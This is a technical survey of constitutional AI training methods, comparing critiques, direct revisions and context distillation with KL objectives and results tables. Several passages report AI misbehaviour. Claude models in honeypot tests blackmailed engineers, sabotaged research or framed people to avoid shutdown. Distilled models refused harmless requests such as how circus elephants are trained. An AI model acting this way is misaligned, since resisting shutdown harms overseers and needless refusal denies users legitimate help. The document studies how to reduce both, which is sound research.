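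Bell and colleagues trained five models to run the whole loop themselves. On principles not seen in training, an LLM judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained models, which were prompted to run the loop, in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. The trained models also revised more often. When both versions had revised, the trained models still won 55.0% to 82.9% of comparisons, although for two of the five the margin was within the error. Training had apparently made the models better at revising, not just more likely to revise. But it changed the critic and the reviser together, and the experiment had no version that revised without a critique.

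Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a small model may need to write out a critique, while a larger one can work out the same points as it writes the revision. If so, current models would need critiques even less for requests that plainly ask for help with a crime. They might still benefit from critiques when a principle is unfamiliar or when several principles conflict.

### Critiques as a record

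A critique reliably shows why an answer changed only if the reviser used it. The inaccurate critiques of 2022 often came before good revisions, so someone reading them could be misled about why an answer had changed. Bell and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their trained models. Given their results, a model's final answer may not follow from its written reasoning.

Developers can measure whether the reviser uses the critique. Kim and colleagues had a judge model rate how closely each revision followed its critique, separately from how good the critique was. Developers can also give the reviser a critique of a different answer and see whether the revision changes. If it doesn't, the content of the original critique had no effect on the revision.

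Even if written critiques are an imperfect record, they can help developers find faults in the procedure. They let Chacón Menke and Phan distinguish a model that had missed the harm from one that had noticed it and merely added a warning. With direct revisions, both failures would have looked the same, because the answer stayed harmful. The first calls for a better critique prompt, and the second for a firmer revision request. A developer who wants only this benefit could generate critiques for a few hundred drafts and revise the rest directly. Those critiques would show where the model's judgment is weak, but they would not be a record of how the training data was produced.

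### Training on both kinds of revision

Later work has come close to training models on both critiqued and direct revisions for written principles, but has not quite done it. Kim and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Qwen3-8B on revisions guided by different critics. Revisions guided by the trained critic scored 1.29 points higher than those guided by the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, but the models trained on them differed by only 0.55 points. Filtering probably narrowed the gap, because the researchers trained only on revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, which removed many of the weaker critic's failures. Developers who filter revisions well may therefore have less need for good critiques. The researchers did not train a model on direct revisions.

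The closest test of this question is *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student model learns from rewriting its own faulty solutions. The student normally receives a critique and the correct answer while rewriting. Removing the critique lowered its average accuracy after training by 5.90 points, compared with 0.85 for removing the correct answer and 1.46 for replacing both with generic feedback. Removing only the critique probably does the most harm because the student jumps to the answer without fixing its reasoning, and then learns to do that. The teacher model also receives the feedback when it scores the rewrite, so the critique affects the scoring as well as the student's text.

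Other experiments vary the critique in the training text. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained three models on the same problems, student answers and corrected answers, differing only in whether the critiques were relevant, taken from other problems or generic. On grade-school math, the three models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%, but the base model already scored 85.3%, so the test had little room to show a difference. *Double-Checker* (2025) and *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) report gains from training on the critiques themselves, whereas SL-CAI trains only on the revised answers. Anthropic's 2026 ablation of rewriting instead tests whether to revise a draft at all.

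An experiment that settled the question would start from one set of drafts, with the same principle drawn for each, and produce revisions in five ways:

1. The model revises directly, with the wording of both the critique and revision requests in its prompt.
2. The model writes general reasoning about the principle, of about the same length as a critique, without seeing the draft, and then revises.
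3. The model writes its own critique and then revises.
4. The model revises with a critique of another draft under the same principle.
5. The model revises with a critique that a person or a stronger model has checked and corrected.

If $S_i$ is the score of the model trained on the $i$-th set, then

$$S_3 - S_1 = (S_2 - S_1) + (S_3 - S_2),$$

where the first bracket estimates the value of extra computation and the second the value of examining this particular draft. The difference $S_5 - S_3$ is what the developer loses through inaccurate critiques. To find out which inaccuracies matter, the researchers could copy a method from *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026). It starts with good human critiques and uses a language model to damage one property at a time: accuracy, completeness or advice on how to fix the fault.

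Each set would need the same number of examples and the same helpful answers mixed in, and the researchers should train several models on each because results vary between runs. They should also repeat the experiment at different model sizes, with reasoning switched on and off. A sixth set could use the computation saved by skipping critiques to revise responses to more prompts directly, as a developer would.

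*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes filtering critiques, keeping one only if it is relevant and the revision it prompts is correct, since a revision can succeed for reasons unrelated to its critique. Refusals have no answer key to check against, so the researchers would have to either skip filtering or apply the same judge to every set.

The tests should cover fresh red-team prompts, ordinary requests and borderline questions that a model might refuse too readily, with human raters who do not know which model wrote which answer. They would need about 3,800 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts and one that does so for 12%. If direct revisions worked as well as revisions based on self-critiques at that scale, and only those based on corrected critiques did better, developers would have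 reason to pay for a better critic and stop having the model criticize itself.

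## Context distillation: writing the answer with the principles in the prompt

A direct revision leaves out the critique but still needs a draft. Context distillation leaves out the draft too. The model answers with the principles in its prompt, and the developer then trains it to answer the same way without them. Huang and colleagues' concept-writing test gives some reason to expect the prompting step to work, since stating the full requirement in the first prompt beat revising towards it.

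### Answering with the principles, training without them

Let $c$ be the constitution, $x$ a user's prompt and $p_0$ the model before training. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Put $c$ and $x$ in the context and sample an answer $y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)$.
2. Delete $c$.
3. Fine-tune the model on the pair $(x, y)$.

With the wifi question, the model would read the principles first and, if it followed them, decline with reasons on its first attempt. The training pair has the same format as one from the critique-and-revision loop, but takes one generation instead of the three that a single round needs. Khursheed and colleagues produced their constitution examples for gpt-oss-20b this way.

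After training, the model should behave without $c$ as the original did with it. As an objective, this means minimizing

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt is the teacher, and $p_\theta$ is the student. In ordinary distillation the teacher is a different and usually stronger model. Here the two start with identical parameters, and the student learns only from the difference between their prompts.

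Fine-tuning on sampled answers already minimizes this objective on average, because the SFT loss equals the teacher's entropy plus this divergence. But a sampled token shows only which token the teacher chose, not how likely the alternatives were. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) therefore trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. Storing probabilities for all 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens at each position takes a lot of memory, so they approximated them with 100 samples per position.

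In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer, without the constitution, and the prompted teacher scores each token of it. The objective swaps the two distributions:

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(y \mid c, x)\big)\Big].$$

The main advantage of on-policy distillation is that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. If it begins an answer to the wifi question with "Sure, you can use", the teacher's probabilities for the next tokens reflect the principles. A dataset of the teacher's answers may contain no such opening, so a student trained on it may never learn to recover from one. But the on-policy version needs the teacher's token probabilities throughout training, while the simple version needs only text.

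### What each direction penalizes

Suppose every answer to the wifi question is either a refusal or help. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher refuses 80% of the time. The student, without it, refuses 30% of the time. The first objective gives

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 \approx 0.53 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The on-policy objective gives

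$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx -0.294 + 0.877 \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}.$$

The terms of the second sum are also the scores that the student's answers receive. When the student refuses, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.3/0.8) = -0.98$, and training makes the refusal more likely. When it helps, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$, and training makes that answer less likely.

Both objectives reach zero when the student refuses exactly 80% of the time, so a perfectly distilled student would still help one in five would-be intruders. A developer using the simple version can discard the harmful fifth of the sampled answers before training, and the student may then do better than its teacher. The on-policy version has no fixed set of answers to filter, so removing the teacher's failures requires an additional reward.

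The two directions differ more when the student makes a particular kind of mistake. Suppose that the teacher gives a reasoned refusal 50% of the time, a bare refusal 49% of the time and help 1% of the time, and compare two students:

| Model | Reasoned refusal | Bare refusal | Help | Teacher-to-student divergence | Student-to-teacher divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
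| Student that still helps too often | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Student that has stopped explaining | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.62 | 0.64 |

The first direction heavily penalizes a student for rarely doing something the teacher often does, so the student that has stopped explaining gets a penalty over 20 times larger than the one that helps too often. The second direction, often called reverse KL, penalizes a student for doing things the teacher rarely does. It doubles the penalty for excess help, and the student that has stopped explaining gets a penalty only about four times larger than the other's. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore settle on one of the teacher's habits and lose the rest with only a modest penalty. Reverse KL is partly good for safety, since harmful answers are the ones a developer most wants to exclude, but it can also lead the student to stop explaining.

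### Anthropic's 4,600-word prompt

Anthropic introduced context distillation a year before Constitutional AI, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. It included no principles and no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet prompted models often avoided harmful behavior.

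The prompt was awkward to use because it took up most of the models' 8,192-token context. The researchers considered fine-tuning on its text, but that has a different effect from conditioning on it. They gave the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes very confident about counting, but doesn't learn to start a new text at 64. Similarly, training on the text of a constitution makes a model better at predicting that text, but doesn't necessarily make it answer as though the constitution were in its context.

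The researchers instead put the prompt in the context of a 52-billion-parameter model and ran the model on ordinary text, half of it general pretraining data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. At each position, they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped the rest into one category. They then fine-tuned models of every size to match these probabilities without the prompt. The student therefore trained on the teacher's predictions about existing text, whereas in the current version it trains on answers the teacher has written.

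Distillation kept most of the prompt's effect. On toxicity tests, the large distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time, which the researchers considered weak evidence of a small loss. Using the 52-billion-parameter model as the teacher for every size may have helped the small models, which performed worse on coding tasks when the prompt was in their context.

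*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) provides more recent evidence that this kind of training does less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. To teach models the content of new documents, the researchers split each document, gave the teacher the earlier part as context, and trained the student, which did not see that part, to match the teacher's predictions for a later sentence. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the documents directly, its instruction-following score fell by nearly 15 points and its math score by over 25. With context distillation, each fell by less than 5 points, and the model learned more of the new material. This is probably because the training targets come from the model's own predictions, so they are close to what it would write anyway. The documents were news stories and biomedical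 texts, so the result may not carry over exactly to a constitution.

### Teaching instructions and replacing them

Snell and colleagues turned the idea into a general recipe. The developer supplies a source of inputs, a detailed prompt for the teacher, a shorter one for the student, and a rule for extracting the final answer from the teacher's output. The extraction rule lets the teacher reason in writing while the student learns only the conclusion. (Deliberative alignment, a later method from OpenAI, trains the model to reason about its written rules instead.)

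In one test, the teacher's prompt contained a task description and four worked examples, while the student received only the raw input. Across ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on Rouge-L, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer. The student scored 9.0 before distillation, because its input did not describe the task, and 34.7 afterwards. Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap, and the student processed about one eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

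A second test bears on what happens when a developer changes its constitution. The researchers trained a student to perform four classification tasks when given only a number for each, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When the training inputs for each number came from one task, the student reached 68% accuracy with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, because it had learned to recognize the kind of text and was ignoring the number. When every number appeared with a mixture of inputs, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

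Constitutional training could fail in the same way. If every answer written under the constitution responds to an obvious red-team prompt, a student can learn to decline anything that looks like one, which is easier than learning what the principles mean. A developer can make this less likely by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and harmful requests that look ordinary.

### Dromedary: sixteen principles and no critique

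The first well-known use of the method with a list of principles was Dromedary, an assistant that Sun, Shen and colleagues built from LLaMA-65b, a pretrained Meta model that had received no instruction training. They wrote sixteen principles for it in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). One told the assistant to discourage illegal or harmful activity, and others covered candor about its limits, clarifying questions, step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that might be out of date.

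The researchers placed all sixteen principles in the prompt with five worked examples. In each example, the assistant writes private "internal thoughts" before it answers. When asked who is president of the United States in 2025, it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge apply. It then tells the user about this limit and gives the information it has. These thoughts serve partly as a critique, but they come before the answer, so the model plans with the principles instead of checking a finished draft against them. The model also decides which principles apply, whereas the 2022 loop draws one at random.

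The model wrote most of the training prompts, starting from 175 seed tasks and 20 kinds of question that a fixed model tends to get wrong. After it answered them, the researchers deleted the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the remaining prompts and answers. People wrote fewer than 300 lines in total.

The fine-tuned model tended to be too brief and sometimes recited encyclopedia passages instead of answering. The researchers therefore distilled a second time with a prompt that asked for detailed answers.

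| Model | Harmlessness, choosing the better of two answers | Same test, all categories | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b | 71% | 77% | 57% | 53% |
| Dromedary after the first distillation | 91% | 85% | 74% | 57% |
| Dromedary after both | 91% | 83% | 72% | 61% |

The table shows a large gain in recognizing harmless answers. The second step made answers more informative but slightly lowered two of the other scores. The first two columns measure how well the model chooses between finished answers, so they are weaker evidence of how well it writes its own. The researchers saw it occasionally invent information, which violated their principles. They did not test what each principle contributed.

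Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model beat the same base model with the principles in its prompt. They suggest that training directly on good answers generalizes better than prompting. This is plausible for a model with no instruction training, which might follow a long prompt unevenly. A model from 2026 follows prompts far better, so fine-tuning would probably improve it less.

Their method also requires all the principles to fit in the context at once, and sixteen principles with five examples took over 1,700 tokens. A critique-and-revision loop can draw on a list of any length because it uses one principle at a time. For a much longer constitution, a developer can use Snell and colleagues' recipe to split the text among several teacher prompts and train one student on all of them, though principles that qualify one another would have to stay in the same prompt.

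Dromedary had no reinforcement learning stage, whereas Bai and colleagues used their supervised stage mainly to prepare for one. A context-distilled model could also be the starting point for reinforcement learning, in which case a modest difference in quality between it and a model trained on revisions might matter little.

### Distilling a risk-averse character

Recent work uses the on-policy version more often. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used it to make AI agents cautious with their own resources. The reasoning is that a misaligned but risk-averse agent would prefer a modest, certain payment for cooperating to a small chance of gaining much more by rebelling, so people could afford to make deals with it.

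The researchers set a precise target. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion values a change of $x$ dollars at

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

Such an agent values a coin flip for \$100 at about \$38, so it takes a sure \$40 instead. It should still prefer a 75% chance of \$600 to a sure \$5, because the aim is a certain degree of caution, not a refusal to gamble.

The constitution had 8 to 13 first-person traits, such as a statement that money and computing power have steeply diminishing value for the model. The teacher was the model with this text in its system prompt, and the student was the same model with a small set of added trainable parameters. In each of 500 steps, the student answered 32 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions four times each, and training moved its probabilities for every token toward the teacher's. The main benchmark presents decisions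 as choices between two options with stated probabilities, and none of the training questions took that form.

The baselines were models trained on examples in the benchmark's format. One was trained on 1,000 worked answers and another on 600 pairs of better and worse answers. A third was trained on 1,000 worked answers, with 300 of the questions replaced by ones where two or three options were equally good. The distilled models had not seen the benchmark's format, but they were competitive with the baselines on its main tests, though not consistently better.

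The researchers then changed the format, for instance by placing the decision inside a larger task, requiring a tool call or stating probabilities in words. On the two Qwen models, the best distilled student made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the baselines. When the researchers removed the list of options and asked the models to allocate money freely, the baselines often answered in their training template and bet the whole budget, apparently because they had learned a procedure for one kind of question. On the two Gemma models, however, the baselines did as well as the distilled student or better. The larger Gemma student was also too cautious on every question where the gamble was the right choice.

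The comparison favors distillation in one respect, because the researchers picked the best of twelve distilled students per model but ran each baseline only once. They chose it by its score on the standard benchmark, before testing the new formats, which limits the problem. Improvement on the standard benchmark did not predict the students' advantage on the new formats. The Gemma students came close to their prompted teachers on the standard benchmark and the Qwen students improved much less, but the Qwen students had the clearest advantage on the new formats.

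Dhoot and colleagues also varied the constitution and found that traits phrased as statements of character ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than traits phrased as procedures. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Kyrychenko and colleagues had found a tiny difference in the opposite direction, but their models were choosing between finished answers. The length of training mattered more than the wording. The Gemma models barely changed for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so a short trial run would have suggested that the method didn't work on them.

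The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to choose a smaller reward sooner over a larger one later. Their general knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original models'.

### When the prompted model is too cautious

Putting a safety constitution in the teacher's prompt can make its answers worse before distillation begins. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. The constitution made the teacher's answers shorter, more uniform and more cautious, and on-policy distillation then made the student's answers shorter still.

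In one example, a user asks how circus elephants are trained. The original model says the methods are widely considered abusive, then describes them. The distilled model first declines to help, although the user did not ask for help with anything harmful, and then briefly condemns the methods. It was also less helpful on average, winning 25% of helpfulness comparisons against the original model in one test and 22% in another, where 50% would mean no change.

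The researchers think reverse KL made this worse, which fits the three-answer example above, where a student could stop explaining for a modest penalty. They also tried adding forward KL at tokens where the teacher was uncertain. Helpfulness recovered to 46% in the first test, but the safety gain almost vanished. In their mathematical account, a constitution mostly specifies what to avoid and doesn't describe a good answer. If caution and expressiveness conflict inside the model, training it away from harm will also make its answers shorter and flatter.

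Their remedy, abbreviated COPSD, was to fix the teacher before using it for on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples with the constitution in the prompt. For ordinary requests, the target was the original model's own answer, so the teacher learned not to become terse when the constitution was present. For risky requests, stronger models wrote answers under the constitution, LLM judges filtered them, and the original model rewrote them in its own style. The researchers then sampled from these rewrites to match the length of the original model's usual answers.

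| Test for Qwen3-VL-4B | Original model | Plain on-policy distillation | COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V, helpfulness win rate | 50.0 | 25.0 | 81.3 |
| BeaverTails-V, safety win rate | 50.0 | 64.5 | 77.8 |
| SPA-VL, safety win rate | 50.0 | 54.0 | 69.8 |
| SIUO, safety score | 68.9 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| MSS-Bench, safety score | 77.3 | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| VLSBench, safety score | 68.6 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
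| VLGuard, safety score | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.1 |

COPSD clearly restored helpfulness. On safety, it beat plain distillation on three of the six tests and did worse on the other three, by more than ten points on VLGuard. Some of plain distillation's gains there may have come from refusing almost everything that looked risky, and a teacher that refuses more selectively loses those gains. Some of COPSD's improvement may also have come from the stronger models that wrote its safe answers.

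When the researchers trained the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two, the student's safety win rate on BeaverTails-V fell from 77.8 to 55.7. When they left out the original model's own answers, safety held up but the student's score on a visual math test fell from 72.7 to 64.6. Bai and colleagues had mixed unrevised helpful answers into their training set for a similar reason.

### Putting the principles back

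Context distillation trains the student to do well without the constitution in its prompt. The objective doesn't cover how the student behaves when the constitution is in the prompt again, which could easily happen if a developer also uses it as a system prompt. The repetition is plausibly harmless.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, distilled models in 14 settings covering medical questions, classification of harmful posts, simple games and math, then tested each student with and without the original context. In 8 of the 14, restoring the context lowered accuracy and often turned right answers into wrong ones. After distillation, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the original prompt but 65.3% with it, which was below the 73.2% it had scored with that prompt before distillation. In a navigation game, one student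 lost 41% of the games it had won without the context when the context was restored.

They trace the damage to this gap in the objective, which constrains the student only when the context is absent. To close it, they added a second term with a weight $\beta$:

$$L = L_{\text{on}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid c, x)\big)\Big].$$

The bar means that training treats the student's behavior without the context as fixed, so this term only pulls its behavior with the context toward its behavior without it. The term reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 settings, by 7.2 points on average. On the medical questions, the share of right answers that the prompt turned wrong fell from 15.7% to 1.6%.

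The added term can hurt performance when the student has not fully learned what was in the context. In one game, a student won 73% of the time without hints and 87% with them. With the added term, its win rate with hints fell to 70%, because training had tied its behavior with hints to its weaker behavior without them. All of these results come from a single training run per setting.

Bell and colleagues avoided part of the problem in their Reflect experiment by leaving the constitution in half of the training examples. Wang and colleagues tried a related approach, training the student to match the teacher both with and without the context. In the one setting where they compared the methods, the student's accuracy with the context dropped sharply early in training and then slowly recovered. That experiment used on-policy training on medical questions, so it does not rule out Bell and colleagues'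 simpler mixture for SFT. A developer can easily check for the problem by running the same safety tests on the finished model with and without the constitution in its prompt.

### The teacher's mistakes and the hidden principles

A distilled model learns its teacher's interpretation of the principles. If the teacher takes a principle about protecting children to rule out frank medical answers, the student's training data will contain vague medical answers, and no draft or critique will show where they came from. Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's score as the upper limit on the student's in most cases. Across their ten tasks, the student tended to gain more from distilling written explanations where adding those explanations to the prompt had helped more (correlation 0.75).

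Some students have outperformed their teachers, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Sun and colleagues' student beat an unusually weak teacher, a pretrained model following a long prompt. Wen and colleagues report that their student surpassed its teacher, but in that comparison they tested the teacher without the constitution it had while teaching. On the altered formats, Dhoot and colleagues' Qwen students did outperform the same model with the constitution in its prompt, but it is unclear why.

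A prompted model may also refer to text that the user cannot see, with phrases like "in line with principle 4" or "my guidelines prevent me from". Fine-tuning on such answers would teach the student to cite rules that are no longer in its context. Dromedary's worked examples mentioned rule numbers only in the internal thoughts, which the researchers then deleted. A developer can also discard or resample answers that mention principles or guidelines. The on-policy version carries less of this risk, because the student writes the answers without having seen the principles and is unlikely to cite them by number.

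Wen and colleagues compared the words in the hidden context with the words in their students' answers and found little overlap, at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the students were not copying the constitution. But a short reference to unnamed guidelines would hardly affect the measure.

Dhoot and colleagues addressed this problem by instructing the teacher, in its prompt, not to disclose its traits or comment on them, which they thought would be jarring in conversation. A student that copies the teacher faithfully may also learn to keep quiet about its own character. This did not happen in their yes-or-no tests, where the students in which distillation had worked agreed more often with risk-averse statements. But a developer who wants a model to explain its principles when asked would do better to limit the instruction to unprompted remarks.

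## Revising a draft compared with drafting under the principles

A model that has answered with the constitution in its prompt can reread the constitution and revise its answer, which takes at least one more generation. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this revision can add a lot, even though the model has already read the principles once. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on data made with and without the revision, and Bell and colleagues compared the answers themselves in their Reflect experiments.

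### The difficult-advice dataset

In fictional test scenarios, Claude models from 2025 sometimes took drastic action to avoid a shutdown, such as blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to remove this behavior. They measured it with three honeypot evaluations, which tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate, the share of test runs in which it took the bad action, averaged 22% across the three.

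The dataset that worked best, at only 3 million tokens, looks nothing like these tests. The user has the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. Typically the user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data, because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behavior that the researchers wanted to remove. The pipeline has six steps:

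1. Split the constitution into sections, and have Claude list the principles that bear on the problem behavior, which the researchers summarized as a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.
2. For each principle, have Claude invent several types of prompt, and then scenarios of each type.
3. Have Claude draft a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and a user message for each scenario.
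4. Sample a trial answer, and have Claude review the scenario, prompt and answer and then rewrite the prompt.
5. Sample a new answer to the rewritten prompt, with a relevant part of the constitution added to the system prompt.
6. Show a new instance of Claude the prompt, the answer and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to follow the constitution more closely.

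Step 4 is mostly about realism. The researchers told Claude that too many system prompts opened with "You are" or listed tools the model did not have. They also thought the user messages were too tidy, since real people rarely introduce themselves by name or explain their situation in well-organized paragraphs.

In one finished example, a security architect for a power grid describes attacks that move faster than the staff can respond. The grid's rules require human approval before any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity, and the user wants to know how far to raise that limit. Claude declines to name a number, saying the decision belongs to the operations teams, leadership and perhaps regulators. It asks what caused an earlier automated response that cut power to 47,000 customers, then suggests ways to speed up approvals and a tiered system in which only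 easily reversible measures run automatically.

### Removing one rewrite at a time

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on versions of the dataset that left out one of the two rewriting steps.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as released) | 22% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the answers (step 6) | 19% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the prompts (step 4) | 2% |
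| Difficult advice, full pipeline | about 1% |

The version without step 6 is close to plain context distillation. Training on it lowered the misalignment rate by only three points, and adding step 6, which rewrites the answers, lowered it by another eighteen. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect of step 6 as a 19-fold reduction. That ratio is uncertain because the error bars around the final 1% rate include 2%, which would make the reduction less than tenfold. The eighteen-point gap is far too large to be noise.

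This doesn't show that context distillation fails in general. In the same project, answers that Claude wrote under a short added system prompt, with no rewriting, reduced the rate to about 3% when the training scenarios resembled the tests, but that dataset was also about ten times larger. The unrewritten advice answers might have done better with more data, but the researchers don't report testing this.

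It is also unclear which part of step 6 made the difference, because the ablation removes several things at once. The step 6 instance may have had a better prompt than the step 5 instance. Kutasov and colleagues describe the text added in step 5 as a part of the constitution about being safe, while in step 6 Claude received the relevant section and an instruction to align the answer as closely as possible. The two instances also had different jobs. In step 5 Claude talks to a user who wants something from it, in a role assigned by the system prompt, while in step 6 it edits a transcript and has no user to help. The simplest possibility is that seeing the finished draft helps. Giving the step 5 model the full text and instruction from step 6 would have shown how much of the gain came from better prompting.

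The description of step 6 includes no written critique. For a different dataset in the same project, of documents imitating web pages and articles, the rewriting prompt instructs Claude to list a document's problems before improving it, and allows it to copy a good document unchanged. If the advice answers went through a similar prompt, Claude wrote its critique and revision in one generation, as in Reflect. Otherwise, step 6 was a direct revision.

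Kutasov and colleagues think more recent models could probably merge steps 3 and 4, and potentially steps 5 and 6. Merging steps 5 and 6 would bring the method back to context distillation, with a stronger model writing the answers.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) reused the pipeline with Claude Opus 5 and kept the separate rewrite, but did not test whether Opus 5 still needed it. As a control, they generated a second corpus with nearly the same pipeline, including the rewriting, but replaced the constitution with an invented handbook about careful work that contained nothing on ethics, honesty or harm. They then trained small add-on modules for open models on each corpus. The modules trained on constitution data made the models harder to jailbreak, while those trained on handbook data made them easier to jailbreak. Improving the prose through rewriting by a strong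 model is therefore not enough to make data good for safety. Only about a ninth of each corpus was advice, and the rest was fictional stories, so the control does not isolate the effect of the advice data.

### Reflect's prompted drafts and revised answers

In Reflect, the model always drafts with the whole constitution in its prompt, so Bell and colleagues could compare this draft with the final answer to the same question. They took 500 red-team prompts from each of two public datasets and wrote a constitution for each dataset, one with twelve principles and one with ten. GPT-4.1 scored every answer on every principle from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

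| Constitution | Model | Average score, draft | Average score, after Reflect | Violations, draft | Violations, after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
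| Ten principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Ten principles | Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in all six cases, by 27% to 81%. The smallest reduction, for Mistral on the twelve principles, was from 241 violations to 175 out of 6,000 judgments. Even this reduction is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.65 percentage points. The average scores changed much less, because most drafts already followed most principles and revision mainly helped the bad ones.

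Claude 3.5 Haiku's drafts broke the twelve principles more than ten times as often as those of Mistral 7B, which is odd because Mistral 7B is a smaller and older model. The principles may explain this, since most of them require an answer to include something, such as a poetic framing or a historical precedent. A model that refuses a red-team prompt in two plain sentences includes none of these, so it breaks most of the principles while doing nothing harmful. If Claude often answered this way, its 34-point improvement mostly measures how readily it adds the required material when prompted a second time. That is a real gain in following the principles, but it is little evidence about harm.

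Bell and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4.1, against 50 people recruited online. On whether an answer violated a principle, the judge agreed with people 89% of the time for the ten-principle constitution and 81% for the twelve-principle one. People agreed with one another 85% and 80% of the time. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another person, but that is not very reliable for measuring violation rates of 3% or 4%. The comparison between draft and revision is more reliable than either rate alone if the judge makes the same errors on both. It may not, because it is probably biased toward answers that name each principle.

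Revision helps larger models less. It raised the average score on the twelve principles by 0.51 points for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family, by 0.10 for GPT-4.1 mini and by 0.07 for the full GPT-4.1. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the largest model's drafts already averaged 4.85 out of 5. After revision, nano's answers scored 4.61, nearly as high as mini's revised answers.

Revision also did not lower accuracy any further than the prompt already had. On 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini got 87.6% right when it saw only the question. Its score fell to 85.8% with the twelve principles in its prompt and stayed there after revision.

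The main weakness of the comparison is that Reflect uses several times as many tokens as a single draft. A fairer baseline would be a model that writes several prompted drafts, scores them all and returns the best. Bell and colleagues did not test this, so the table shows that revising beats one prompted draft, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

### Whether models spot violations better than they avoid them

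Bell and colleagues explain these results by saying that models spot violations better than they avoid them, which they attribute to the way language models read. When a model writes the first sentence of a draft, it can use only the preceding text and has to plan for twelve principles at once, but when it scores the draft, it can read the whole text and go through the principles one at a time.

Other researchers study the same gap under the name generator-validator consistency. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts by asking a model for an answer and then asking it whether that answer is correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines the ideal as a model that never generates an answer it believes to be wrong. Self-revision would not help such a model, because it would never find a fault in its own draft.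 The size of the gap therefore limits how many violations a model can fix by revising its own drafts.

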